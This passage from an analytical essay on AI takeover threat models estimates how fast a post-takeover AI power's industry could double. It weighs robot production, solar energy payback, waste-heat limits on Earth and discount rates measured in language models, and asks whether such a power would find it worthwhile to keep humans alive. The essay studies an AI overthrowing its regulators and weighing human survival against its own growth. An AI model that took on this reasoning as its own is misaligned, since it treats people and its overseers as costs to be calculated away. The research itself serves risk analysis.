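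Better choices among known methods could shorten the later doublings. In Part 3, Binder removes offices, payroll departments, drivers' cabs and other things that industry needs only because it employs people. Binder also lets each industry choose between present and older production methods. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton than a modern one, which is an advantage if robot workers are cheap and machinery is scarce. Machines could also be flimsier, since a machine that lasts 30 years spends nearly all its life in an economy so large that the machine hardly matters. Together these changes give growth rates of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Binder is confident about removing the offices but much less so about the flimsier machines.

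### From months to weeks

Davidson and Hadshar also use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. Each dollar of physical capital in US manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value in 2022, which suggests a doubling every two years, or faster if AI runs the factories better than people do. The second calculates how quickly a robot earns back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. But building new factories fast enough would raise the cost considerably, so they lengthen this to a year or two before allowing for savings on human engineers and managers.

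The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Davidson and Hadshar's own range is also loose, since they write of a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of an appendix.

Davidson and Hadshar think later doublings could take only weeks or days. They take this upper limit on speed from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They then check whether robots could multiply that fast before they filled the planet. Industries usually get cheaper as they produce more, and in most of the data the pair collected, production has to double between one and five times for costs to halve. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves too. Going from 100,000 humanoid robots to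 100 trillion, the number that 5 per cent of Earth's sunlight could power, takes 30 doublings. If costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours, so they conclude that robots could multiply as fast as flies or rats before the planet was full.

Counting from today's handful of humanoid robots exaggerates the room for improvement, because robots also need mines, smelters and power plants, and industry as a whole starts from a much larger base. Energy use would reach 5 per cent of Earth's sunlight after just under nine doublings from its present level. If costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to about seven weeks, and the whole expansion takes around four years instead of nine. If costs halve only every five doublings, the doubling time falls to three to four months. Davidson and Hadshar warn that some other kind of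 equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit the pace of the whole expansion.

Energy may be what most limits how fast machine industry can grow. The energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited growth, a supply of such panels couldn't grow by more than a tenth a day, so at best it would double about every seven days. Today's large solar plants take about a year to produce the energy used to make their panels. Binder calculates 1.6 years for electricity generation as a whole in an economy that runs on solar power, longer than for any other industry in the comparison.

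Much of that energy goes into making panels last 25 years. Binder, with help from an AI model, has worked out a solar system meant to last only one year. Its panels are plastic films with two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material. They weigh about 100 grams per square metre and are stapled to the ground. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry it 1,000 kilometres. With today's methods of making materials, the whole system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

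The factories that make it also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy most of them are too new to have repaid much of it. In an economy growing at rate g, the average piece of equipment is only 1/g old, so this extra burden rises with the growth rate. The fastest possible rate therefore satisfies

g × (P + C × g) = 1

where P is the direct payback time, 10.4 days, and C is 154 square days, a measure of the energy in the factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build factories lengthens this to 16 days. Binder's other designs give between 9 and 23 days, and even with long waits for transport the doubling time stays within about a month.

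This is a limit on how fast energy supply could grow, not a forecast for industry. The design needs panels that manufacturers don't yet make at scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around five times present power use, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Above all, the rest of industry would have to speed up as well. In Binder's model of the economy with present technology, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools then become the limit. It is physically possible for solar power to double in weeks, but nobody has shown that robots and chips could do the same.

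### The case for slower growth

Some objections to explosive growth are reasons to expect that it will start later, and others that industry will double more slowly once it does. A later start delays the choice between growth and human survival but doesn't make it easier. Slower doublings lengthen the period when most of an AI power's industry is on Earth.

The slow spread of new technology mainly affects the start of the expansion. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* describes a sequence from better models to useful products, early adoption, and finally changes in how whole organisations work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Arvind Narayanan, Cotra sums up his view that AI systems have to fail in real conditions before they improve, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. Binder answers that nobody knows whether human-level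 AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years for it to spread make little difference. An AI power with its own factories wouldn't need customers' consent, but it would still have to test new machines, which could slow the later doublings that depend on new technology.

Robots are far from ready in large numbers. By July 2026 Tesla had not disclosed any verified Optimus robots from its new production line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk had predicted that thousands would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Existing suppliers of precision gears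 could support about 500,000 a year. If demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, they think 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030.

These figures assume that people run the build-out, so they are a poor guide to growth after robots start building robots. Denain and Rivière's wartime examples give more support for fast growth. During the Second World War, US production of fighter planes went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling each year, and synthetic rubber production grew more than fourfold a year. But the government achieved this by taking over car factories and diverting resources from the rest of the economy, which isn't possible when everything has to double at once.

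Lee's concern about repairs applies to the growth rate as well as the start. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week costs much more than its purchase price, and in Binder's model, the growth rate nearly halves if labour is ten times as expensive to replace. Chips could also slow growth. A reader of Part 1 argued that chipmaking is so complex, and its lead times so long, that it might be hard to scale up at any level of spending, perhaps from about the fourth doubling. Binder thinks chips are too small a share of the necessary equipment to delay the rest, but admits to not having looked into this in detail.

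Regulation could hold back growth for as long as people can enforce it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider regulation a serious obstacle but think that holding back growth this way would probably require lasting global cooperation. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth (at least 30 per cent a year) this century at about even. Binder expects some country to allow the robots because the profits would be so large. Regulation would no longer restrain an AI power that had overthrown the regulators, so in a takeover it mostly affects when fast growth starts.

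The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) raises a different problem. New ideas are getting harder to find, and economists estimate that the productivity of US research halves every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply with a simple model in which both machines and research add to output. In the long run, 1 per cent more research effort still raises productivity by about 0.32 per cent. If 1 per cent more machines and AI workers raises output by more than 0.68 per cent on its own, the two effects add up to more than 1 per cent, and growth keeps accelerating. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* predicts that the 0.32 figure would instead fall towards zero with vast numbers of AI researchers.

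Nobody can settle this with present data, but Binder's first estimate doesn't depend on it, since that estimate assumes no research at all. Falling research productivity is therefore an objection to doublings in weeks but not to doublings in about a year. The foundation's more general point about diminishing returns applies to both. Binder's equation assumes that doubling every input doubles output, which can't stay true forever on a planet with a fixed amount of land.

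Human demand wouldn't limit an AI power that builds factories in order to build more factories. The foundation also argues that production can't run far ahead of what people want to buy, and a reader of Part 1 likewise asked who would be buying a car every other day. This is a good objection for an economy that serves human customers.

The objection that some tasks will resist automation has the best historical support. Jones and Tonetti calculate that American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their growth in total factor productivity if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, even with machines improving as they did. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that more workers and machines can't explain. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the slowest tasks limit total output however fast the others improve.

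Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can move to the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a little over four doublings, and Binder expects AI systems to have worked out how to automate the last tasks by then. This works if people can learn the remaining jobs and travel to them. It also means that tasks that are hard to automate would hardly slow the first few doublings but could then stop growth altogether. Until an AI power had automated those tasks, the people who could do them would be among its scarcest resources, and it would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

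## Why an early sacrifice costs more than a late one

An AI power that no longer needs human workers can put all the resources it doesn't use for people into building more machines. Giving up a machine early on also means giving up all the machines it would have helped to build. Suppose industry doubles every year. If the power gives up one factory today, it will have 1,024 fewer factories in ten years, whereas if it waits until then to give one up, it will have only one fewer.

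The model below compares an early sacrifice with a late one for a power that has no rivals and must keep people alive while it grows. Its numbers are round and illustrative. Nobody has measured what share of the power's resources that would take.

### Constant upkeep

Let K be the size of the power's industrial base. In a year the base produces gK of new capacity, after replacing whatever wears out, where g is the growth rate. Upkeep takes a fixed amount c of this output each year, since the number of people and their needs stay the same. The base therefore grows according to

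dK/dt = gK − c

At a size of c/g, output would be just enough to cover upkeep. Whatever the power has beyond that size grows at the full rate g, because gK − c is the same as g × (K − c/g). If the base starts at K₀, its size after a time t is

K(t) = c/g + (K₀ − c/g) × e^(gt)

Without upkeep it would have been K₀ × e^(gt). The difference between the two, as a share of the size without upkeep, is

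lost share = (c / gK₀) × (1 − e^(−gt))

The fraction c / gK₀ is upkeep as a share of the power's initial output. The lost share rises towards that fraction but never passes it. After one doubling, e^(−gt) is one half, so half of the eventual loss has happened. After two doublings, three quarters of the loss has happened.

Suppose an AI power starts with 1,000 units of industry, which would double every year if it reinvested all its output. Its growth rate is 0.693 a year, so it produces 693 units a year at first. If it spends 5 per cent of that initial output, about 35 units a year, on people, it has 1,950 units after one year instead of 2,000, and 972,850 after ten years instead of 1,024,000. It has spent only about 350 units on people by then, but it is 51,150 units smaller, and it stays 5 per cent smaller for as long as growth continues at this rate.

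A lone power can make up the difference by growing for a little longer. A power with half the industry it could have had is one doubling behind, and in general

delay = −log₂(1 − lost share) × doubling time

A 5 per cent loss causes a delay of 0.074 of a doubling time, which is 27 days if industry doubles yearly and about two days if it doubles monthly.

If upkeep of the same people begins one doubling later, it takes the same amount from a base twice as large, so the power loses 2.5 per cent instead of 5. If it begins after ten doublings, the power loses about 0.005 per cent, which is a delay of 37 minutes.

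At the other extreme, growth stops if c reaches gK₀, because upkeep then uses all the output that could have gone into expansion. If c exceeds gK₀, the base shrinks.

Economists use nearly the same equation for very poor countries, where people have to eat before they can save. Steger (2000), in *Economic growth with subsistence consumption*, finds a minimum stock of capital at which a country produces just enough to live on and can't grow. Above that minimum, subsistence takes up a smaller share of income as the country gets richer. In the World Bank figures Steger uses, the average low-income country in the late 1980s had 14 per cent of its income left after bare subsistence, and the average high-income country had 98 per cent. In one of Steger's calculations, a country with less than 1 per cent of its income to spare takes nearly 200 years to get halfway to its long-run growth rate.

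Strulik (2010), in *A Note on Economic Growth with Subsistence Consumption*, showed that how saving and growth change over time in this model doesn't depend on the size of subsistence needs, and that the model fits the historical record reasonably well. This is some evidence that fixed needs become less of a burden as an economy grows, though it comes from economies that grew by a few per cent a year rather than doubling.

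An AI power that kept people at their present standard of living could start close to the point where growth stops. Binder notes that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Suppose upkeep took 90 per cent of the output a power could otherwise use for growth. The power would end up with a tenth of the industry it could have had, but with industry doubling every year, it would be only 3.3 years behind. At 99 per cent it would be 6.6 years behind. Upkeep would have to take practically all of that output to delay a lone power by decades.

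### Restraints and ceilings

Keeping people alive in the open could also require limits on industry, which, unlike food and shelter, would not have a fixed cost.

A proportional restraint slows growth by the same percentage however large the power becomes. For example, a power might run all its factories a little more slowly to reduce pollution, and so grow 5 per cent more slowly. In the time an unrestrained power doubles n times, this one doubles 0.95n times, so it is smaller by a factor of 2^(0.05n). When the unrestrained power has doubled ten times, the restrained one is 29 per cent smaller, and after 20 doublings it is half the size.

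Binder's newest growth estimate includes a much larger restraint of this kind. An economy that reinvested half its output and gave the other half to people would double every 20 months, or six times in ten years. The flow of goods to people would double at the same rate, so they would keep getting richer and their share of output would stay at half. If the economy reinvested everything, it would double about twelve times in ten years and end up about 64 times as large as if it had given half away.

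A growth ceiling, such as the limit set by heat from industry on Earth, does not hold back an AI power until the power reaches it. After that, the power misses every further doubling. It is half the size it could have been after one missed doubling, a quarter after two, and about a thousandth after ten.

The table compares the three, counting the doublings that a power would have completed if it had made no sacrifice.

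| Sacrifice | Lost after 1 doubling | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Delay after 10 yearly doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant upkeep: 5 per cent of initial output | 2.5% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 27 days |
| Proportional restraint: growth 5 per cent slower | 3.4% | 16% | 29% | 50% | 6 months |
| Growth ceiling: 32 times the starting size | 0 | 0 | 97% | 99.997% | 5 years |

Only constant upkeep becomes a smaller burden simply because it starts later. By contrast, a 5 per cent cut in growth that lasts for one doubling time makes a power 3.4 per cent smaller whether it comes in the first year or the fortieth. The timing of restraints and ceilings matters because they apply to industry on Earth. While nearly all of a power's industry is on Earth, a rule that slows factories there slows the whole power. Once Earth holds only a thousandth of its industry, the same rule hardly affects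 its growth, and a ceiling on Earth no longer stops it from expanding elsewhere.

### When growth speeds up or runs out

The model assumes that g never changes. In a real expansion it would change a great deal, as machines improved and the best ores ran out, and a power couldn't keep doubling forever. The delay is more useful than the lost share for thinking about this. Once constant upkeep has become a negligible part of output, a power follows nearly the same path as one that never paid it, some days later. How much smaller it is at any moment depends on how much it grows in those days:

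lost share ≈ delay × current growth rate

Falling returns reduce the loss. In Binder's tables, the growth rate at wartime hours drops from 0.79 a year to 0.50 if mining and drilling need five times as much equipment, and to 0.32 if they need ten times as much. At a growth rate of 0.32, a 27-day delay leaves a power only about 2.4 per cent smaller than it would have been.

The loss is larger if technology improves with scale. Suppose costs halve every three doublings, as Davidson and Hadshar thought possible, so that industry which at first doubles in a year eventually doubles in seven weeks. Upkeep at 5 per cent of initial output then delays the power by only 16 days, because output outgrows the upkeep sooner. But by the time the power doubles every seven weeks, that delay leaves it about 20 per cent smaller than it would have been, four times the loss in the simple model. If growth becomes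 very fast, small early sacrifices should therefore reduce a power's size on a given date by more, even though they delay it less.

Growth must eventually slow. Hanson (2008), writing about the far edge of interstellar colonisation, argues that abilities are hard to forecast even a few doublings ahead, but that a civilisation a million years from now has probably long since reached hard limits. Even at one doubling a century, a million years would contain 10,000 doublings, and fewer than 300 would turn a single atom into more atoms than the observable universe contains.

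A lone power recovers nearly all of its loss when it reaches such a limit. If the limit is the Sun's whole output, a power that is 27 days behind gets there 27 days late. The 5 per cent gap closes during those 27 days because the power is still growing, whereas without the burden it would already have reached the limit and stopped. From then on it collects as much light as it would have done anyway, apart from the tiny amount it still spends on people.

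If the AI power expands to other stars, the speed of its ships limits its growth. At a steady speed, the volume it has reached grows with the cube of its travelling time, so a small delay reduces that volume by a fraction equal to three times the delay divided by the travelling time. After 1,000 years, a 27-day delay makes the volume 0.02 per cent smaller. Some galaxies also recede permanently out of reach during the delay, but at Ord's rate, 27 days loses only about one part in 70 billion of everything the power could have reached.

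The same 27 days are therefore a loss of 5 per cent if we measure the power during its expansion, but of one part in 70 billion if we measure it at the end. A lone power can wait for the end, but a power with a rival may not be able to, since the rival could take the missing 5 per cent for itself.

A power can recover from a ceiling in the same way, if it eventually gets past it. Five years at a ceiling delays its expansion by five years, which loses it about a billionth of the reachable universe. A power stuck below the ceiling permanently would lose almost everything, so a lone power loses little to a ceiling only if it can move its industry into space.

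### The decision rule

A power spares humans if it is willing to give up a larger share of its resources for them than it would lose by sparing them. Both shares have to be shares of the same total. A power that cares about its final total should compare the share it is willing to give up with the loss at the end of the expansion, not the loss after ten doublings.

A patient lone power willing to give up a billionth of what it could ever reach would accept a five-year delay. If its industry doubles yearly, it could devote 97 per cent of its initial output to people, because the remaining 3 per cent would double back to the initial level in five years (1 − 2^(−5) ≈ 0.97). It could instead stay at a growth ceiling for five years, or accept 5 per cent slower growth from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output, which would take about 2.3 years longer.

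If the AI power would give up only a trillionth, it would accept a delay of about two days, which at a yearly doubling corresponds to upkeep of about 0.4 per cent of its initial output. The 5 per cent in the example would be too much. But after four doublings, the same amount of upkeep would be less than 0.4 per cent of output, so this power would have been willing to keep people alive if it had first had to support them four years later.

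A power with so little interest in people would have every reason to look for ways to delay the sacrifice of sparing them, and it might find some. But it can't kill people early in its expansion, when sparing them takes the greatest sacrifice, and then change its mind later.

### An impatient power

If a power discounts the future at a rate r per year, it values something that arrives a year late at e^(−r) of its original worth. If sparing people delays its whole expansion by t years, the expansion loses a fraction 1 − e^(−rt) of its value to the power, which is about rt for short delays.

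Even a very low discount rate is enough to change the answer. According to the Redwood Research notes, extremely small motivations might not protect people if a month's delay reduces what an AI stands to gain by much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of 0.0012 per cent a year produces a loss of one part in a million per month. At that rate, a reward takes about 58,000 years to lose half its value, which is further ahead than any human institution plans.

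The last column of the table below is the longest delay a power would accept if it were willing to give up a thousandth of what it values, far more than the billionths in the usual argument.

| Yearly discount rate | Loss from a 27-day delay | Longest delay worth a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| None, only receding galaxies | 1 part in 70 billion | about 5 million years |
| 0.0012 per cent | about 1 part in a million | about 80 years |
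| 3.8 per cent | 0.28 per cent | 10 days |
| 11.4 per cent | 0.84 per cent | 3 days |

The last two rates come from tests of real AI systems. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 language models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The interest rate that best fitted each model's choices ranged from 3.8 per cent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models were mostly more consistent, and adding the user's name to the question hardly changed the results.

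A power that discounted at 3.8 per cent and was willing to give up a thousandth would accept a delay of only ten days. It would therefore refuse upkeep that took 5 per cent of its initial output, which would delay it by 27 days. It would agree to the same upkeep about 18 months later, once its industry had nearly tripled in size. Greenblatt gives a 30 per cent chance that an AI would be motivated to give up more than a thousandth, so with discount rates like these, even many AIs that care a good deal about people might not spare them at the start.

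If a power values resources in proportion to their amount, it never counts a constant upkeep of 5 per cent as a loss of more than 5 per cent, however steeply it discounts the future. The loss from a ceiling, however, grows with the discount rate. Five years at a ceiling would be a loss of 17 per cent to a power that discounts at 3.8 per cent a year, and 43 per cent to one that discounts at 11.4 per cent. Impatience therefore threatens an intact Earth more than it threatens people in shelters.

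In *EconEvals*, a model that picks between sums of money for a user is probably applying what it has learned about how people should handle money, including the interest they could earn. The resulting rates shouldn't be read as forecasts of how an AI would choose when to take over a galaxy. *EconEvals* leaves open whether the rates carry over to other situations, and other tests give quite different ones.

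Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire for measuring impatience in people and found that language models discounted the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people do. Step-by-step reasoning made a small model less patient, but made a model twice its size more patient. The researchers also offered one small model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and told it that only results within a deadline of one to five years would count. About half the time, it chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late, mostly because of the order of the options. The strongest commercial models chose the $20,000 at least 95 per cent of the time. More capable models seem to have a more coherent attitude to time, though these tests can't show what attitude a system able to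 take over the world would have.

The shape of the discounting matters as well as the rate. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o discounts hyperbolically, as people do, and that this shape fits larger models better than smaller ones. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the wait and k measures impatience. For very distant rewards, k has almost no effect on the share of value lost to a delay, which is roughly the delay divided by the wait. A 27-day delay loses about 0.15 per cent of the value of a reward 50 years away. The loss is negligible if the reward is billions of years away, so a hyperbolic power that cared mainly about reaching distant galaxies would behave almost like a patient one.

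A power that discounts the future hyperbolically might not stick to its plans. With a discount parameter k of 0.002 a day, it would take 95 units now over 100 units in 27 days, but a year in advance it would have preferred to wait for the 100. Such a power could sincerely intend to hold back its industry for people's sake, then change its mind when the time came.

### Patience when people are still useful

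Patience also protects people who produce something the power wants. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares a superintelligence to a ruler who can either seize everything today or tax moderately for ever. Let S be what it gains in the year it seizes everything, s what it can take in each later year from people with no reason to work, and T the yearly tax. If it values next year at δ times this year, it prefers to tax when

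δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose a ruler can either seize everything, gaining 10 this year (S) and 1 in each later year (s), or collect 4 in tax every year (T). The ruler taxes if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year, so it can be very impatient by human standards and still leave people enough to keep working.

This depends on people being worth taxing. If machines replace them so completely that T falls to s, the condition requires δ to be at least 1, which is impossible for a ruler who discounts the future at all. Thompson argues that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, but as Yudkowsky's example of the two countries showed, that doesn't help them if the power can make better use of their land and sunlight. Thompson's model is convincing for the early years, when a power still relies on human labour, but after that people's safety depends on whether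 the power cares about them.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But even an AI that could live for ever may have been trained to finish its tasks quickly, and it would have good reason to discount the future if it expected to lose power soon. If it faces a 10 per cent chance each year of losing everything, it should discount the future at roughly 10 per cent a year for as long as the danger lasts. Binder similarly suggests that political instability or the risk of catastrophe could push discount rates high enough to matter for investment during an industrial explosion.

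Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that a short-sighted AI that did become powerful would take everything at once. Greenblatt says impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover. If both are right, short-sightedness would make a takeover less likely but more deadly.

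Extreme impatience might even prevent the industrial expansion. In Steger's model, people who discount the future faster than capital can grow don't save, so their economy never expands. If industry can double in a year, the discount rate would have to be above about 69 per cent for this to happen. A power that impatient wouldn't overheat the planet with factories, though it might still strip people of whatever it could use straight away.

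## Waste heat: how much industry an inhabited Earth can carry

Factories, computers and robots turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Heat therefore limits how much industry can grow on Earth while people live in the open. The researcher Carl Shulman uses nuclear reactors as an example in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He says an economy could build so many reactors that it no longer needed sunlight for power, but getting rid of the heat would then become the limit, and too many reactors would eventually boil the oceans. 80,000 Hours considers waste heat the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around.

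### Where used energy goes

Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. A moving car stirs the air, and friction within the air turns that motion into heat. Hammering a nail into wood makes the nail hot. Do the Math, a blog by the physicist Tom Murphy, gives these examples along with a few exceptions, such as light beamed into space and the energy stored in tall buildings, which make up a very small part of the total.

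Better machines get more work out of each joule, but the joule still ends up as heat. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), today's best logic circuits typically give off 100,000 times as much heat as the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information. An AI power that had to keep its heat constant could therefore, in principle, still double its computing nearly 17 times. But a power that ignored the heat limit could make the same efficiency improvements, so it would keep its lead.

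Earth can lose heat only by radiating infrared light into space, because conduction and convection need surrounding matter and Earth is surrounded by a near-vacuum. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a perfectly black surface emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A surface that is 1 per cent hotter therefore radiates about 4 per cent more.

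Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun directly. The average over the whole globe, day and night, is 340 watts per square metre. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs the remaining 240 watts. A black surface emits that much at 255 kelvin (−18 °C). Earth's surface is warmer, averaging 288 kelvin (15 °C), because greenhouse gases absorb much of the infrared light it emits and send part of it back down.

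Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add industry to this balance:

240 + Q = τσT⁴

Here Q is the heat from industry in watts per square metre, averaged over the planet, and τ is the effective share of the surface's radiation that escapes, about 0.61 today. If τ stays the same, the warming is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/240)^(1/4) − 1]

Humanity's present energy use adds 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. But a thousand times today's energy use would add 40 watts per square metre, for which the formula gives a warming of 11 degrees.

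### How much warming people could survive

Balbi and Lingam take their danger levels from other research. Ecological models suggest that rapid warming of about 6 degrees could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 12 degrees, heat stress would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 degrees, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose much of its water to space.

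By their formula, industry would reach these levels at about 500, 1,100 and 4,300 times present energy use, which is 9, 10 and 12 doublings. Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1 per cent a year would make its planet uninhabitable in less than about 1,000 years. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would get from today's level to the 12-degree level in ten years.

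The formula leaves out feedbacks, in which warming changes the climate in ways that cause more warming. Melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre. Climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually warms Earth by 3 degrees. Without feedbacks, the warming would be about 1.2 degrees.

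If waste heat has the same effect watt for watt, 8 watts per square metre would be enough for 6 degrees of warming and 16 for 12 degrees. Those amounts correspond to 200 and 400 times present energy use, so with feedbacks each level of warming arrives about 1.4 doublings of energy use sooner. Balbi and Lingam say their formula probably underestimates warming, but it did reasonably well in a rough check against a climate simulation of industrial regions in 2100, giving 0.36 to 1.8 degrees compared with the simulation's 0.44 to 0.54.

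None of these levels would kill everyone at once, since people could move towards the poles or stay in cooled buildings.

### The limit set by moist air

A hotter planet normally radiates more heat, so warming stops at some new temperature. Water vapour can prevent this. As the oceans warm, the air fills with vapour, which blocks most infrared light from the surface. The radiation that reaches space then comes from high in the atmosphere, where the vapour is thin enough to let it through. If the surface warms further, this layer moves higher but stays at about the same temperature, so the planet radiates hardly any more heat.

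A moist atmosphere can emit at most roughly 280 to 300 watts of infrared light per square metre, according to calculations. Earth already has to emit 240 to shed the sunlight it absorbs, which leaves 40 to 60 for industry, or 1,000 to 1,500 times present energy use. The exact figure is uncertain because dry air over the subtropics lets a real planet emit somewhat more, while melting ice and moister air increase the sunlight it absorbs and so leave less for industry.

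Beyond this limit, the surface keeps heating until the oceans have evaporated and the ground is hot enough to glow, at well over 1,000 °C. Shulman is therefore right that enough reactors would boil the oceans. Heating all the seawater to boiling point and evaporating it requires about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. This would take more than 1,000 years if industry gave off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun.

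### Doublings for people and for machines

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, set a lower limit in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), a book about microscopic medical robots. He puts the most heat that human technology could safely release at about 10¹⁵ watts, or 2 watts per square metre, and notes that climatologists had suggested twice as much might melt the polar ice caps. With feedbacks, 2 watts per square metre would eventually warm Earth by about 1.5 degrees, so his limit would keep the climate close to today's.

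Balbi and Lingam also give a maximum for the power an Earth-like civilisation can use. For most stars it is just below Freitas's figure, but it looks like an arithmetic slip, so it doesn't confirm his limit. By their own formula, 2 watts per square metre would cause only 0.6 degrees of warming, far below any of their danger levels.

Machines can work at temperatures that would kill people. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates that diamond parts would burn in air at about 600 to 800 °C and that sapphire would soften at about 1,800 °C. Machines would lose precision at lower temperatures. In one example, a tiny force sensor's rate of false readings rises from 0.2 per cent at 27 °C to 3 per cent at 227 °C and 16 per cent at 727 °C. Most of today's chips would fail well below 227 °C, but machines built for heat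 might work at that temperature.

The table compares these ceilings. The last two rows use Balbi and Lingam's formula, so they ignore feedbacks and the moist-air limit.

| Condition | Industrial heat, watts per square metre | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's 1999 limit | 2 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 6 degrees warmer, with feedbacks | 8 | 200 | 7.6 |
| 12 degrees warmer, with feedbacks | 16 | 400 | 8.6 |
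| Moist-air limit | 40 to 60 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 10 to 10.6 |
| Surface at 100 °C | 435 | 11,000 | 13.4 |
| Surface at 227 °C | 1,900 | 48,000 | 15.6 |

A power that limited warming to 6 degrees would have to stop growing after 7.6 doublings. One that ignored people but stayed below the moist-air limit could grow to between five and eight times that size. If industry doubled every year, the 6-degree limit would put a power two to three years behind one that ignored people, and Freitas's limit would put it more than four years behind.

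The difference would be about eight doublings if the AI could run Earth at 227 °C, but that temperature wouldn't last on a planet with oceans. The AI would have to keep steam out of the air or radiate its heat from above the moist layer. It would also need fuel, since 15.6 doublings would require more power than all the sunlight reaching Earth can supply.

Freitas's 2000 paper shows how much a heat limit can slow growth. He considers robots that consume the biosphere and can each copy themselves in 100 seconds. If heat were no obstacle and the robots could spread quickly enough, one robot's descendants could consume everything alive in about two hours. But building them would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and limiting the warming to 4 degrees would stretch the process to about 20 months. Even with the surface at boiling point, the final and slowest round of copying could take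 12 days. Freitas leaves out greenhouse warming, so the true times for a given temperature would be longer.

### Overshooting the ceiling

The ceilings in the table all assume that Earth has had time to warm fully, but the oceans delay warming. Zhu and Zhu use 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree of surface warming. By that figure, if industry doubled every year, Earth would be less than 2 degrees warmer when energy use reached a thousand times today's level, though that level would eventually warm it by more than 11 degrees. The figure comes from decades of slow warming, during which much of the heat sank deep into the sea. Heat released over a few years would stay nearer the surface and warm it faster.

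People might therefore notice dangerous warming only after industry had grown well past the level they could tolerate. A power that wanted to spare them would have to calculate that limit in advance and stop industrial growth while temperatures were still safe.

The delay also makes the ceiling less strict than it looks. Waste heat stops when the machines do, whereas carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries. If a power ran industry at a thousand times present energy use for one year and then shut it down, the surface would warm by a little over a degree, using Zhu and Zhu's figure. It would warm by about four degrees if the heat stayed in the top 100 metres of the ocean.

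A power might also pump heat into the deep sea. Freitas (2000) puts the heat capacity of the oceans at about 6 × 10²⁴ joules per degree. Five years of industry at a thousand times present energy use would warm them by about half a degree if the heat spread evenly. This would take pumping on an enormous scale and would harm marine life, but a power that needed only a few more years on Earth might find it worthwhile.

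### Forecasts of overheating by AI

Several papers from 2026 calculate when the growth of AI will overheat Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, find that energy use growing at 15 per cent a year would bring the surface to 100 °C in 67 years. They take this growth rate from data centres but apply it to all the energy humanity uses. This makes the date much too early, because AI used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and they expect it to match all other electricity use only around 2050.

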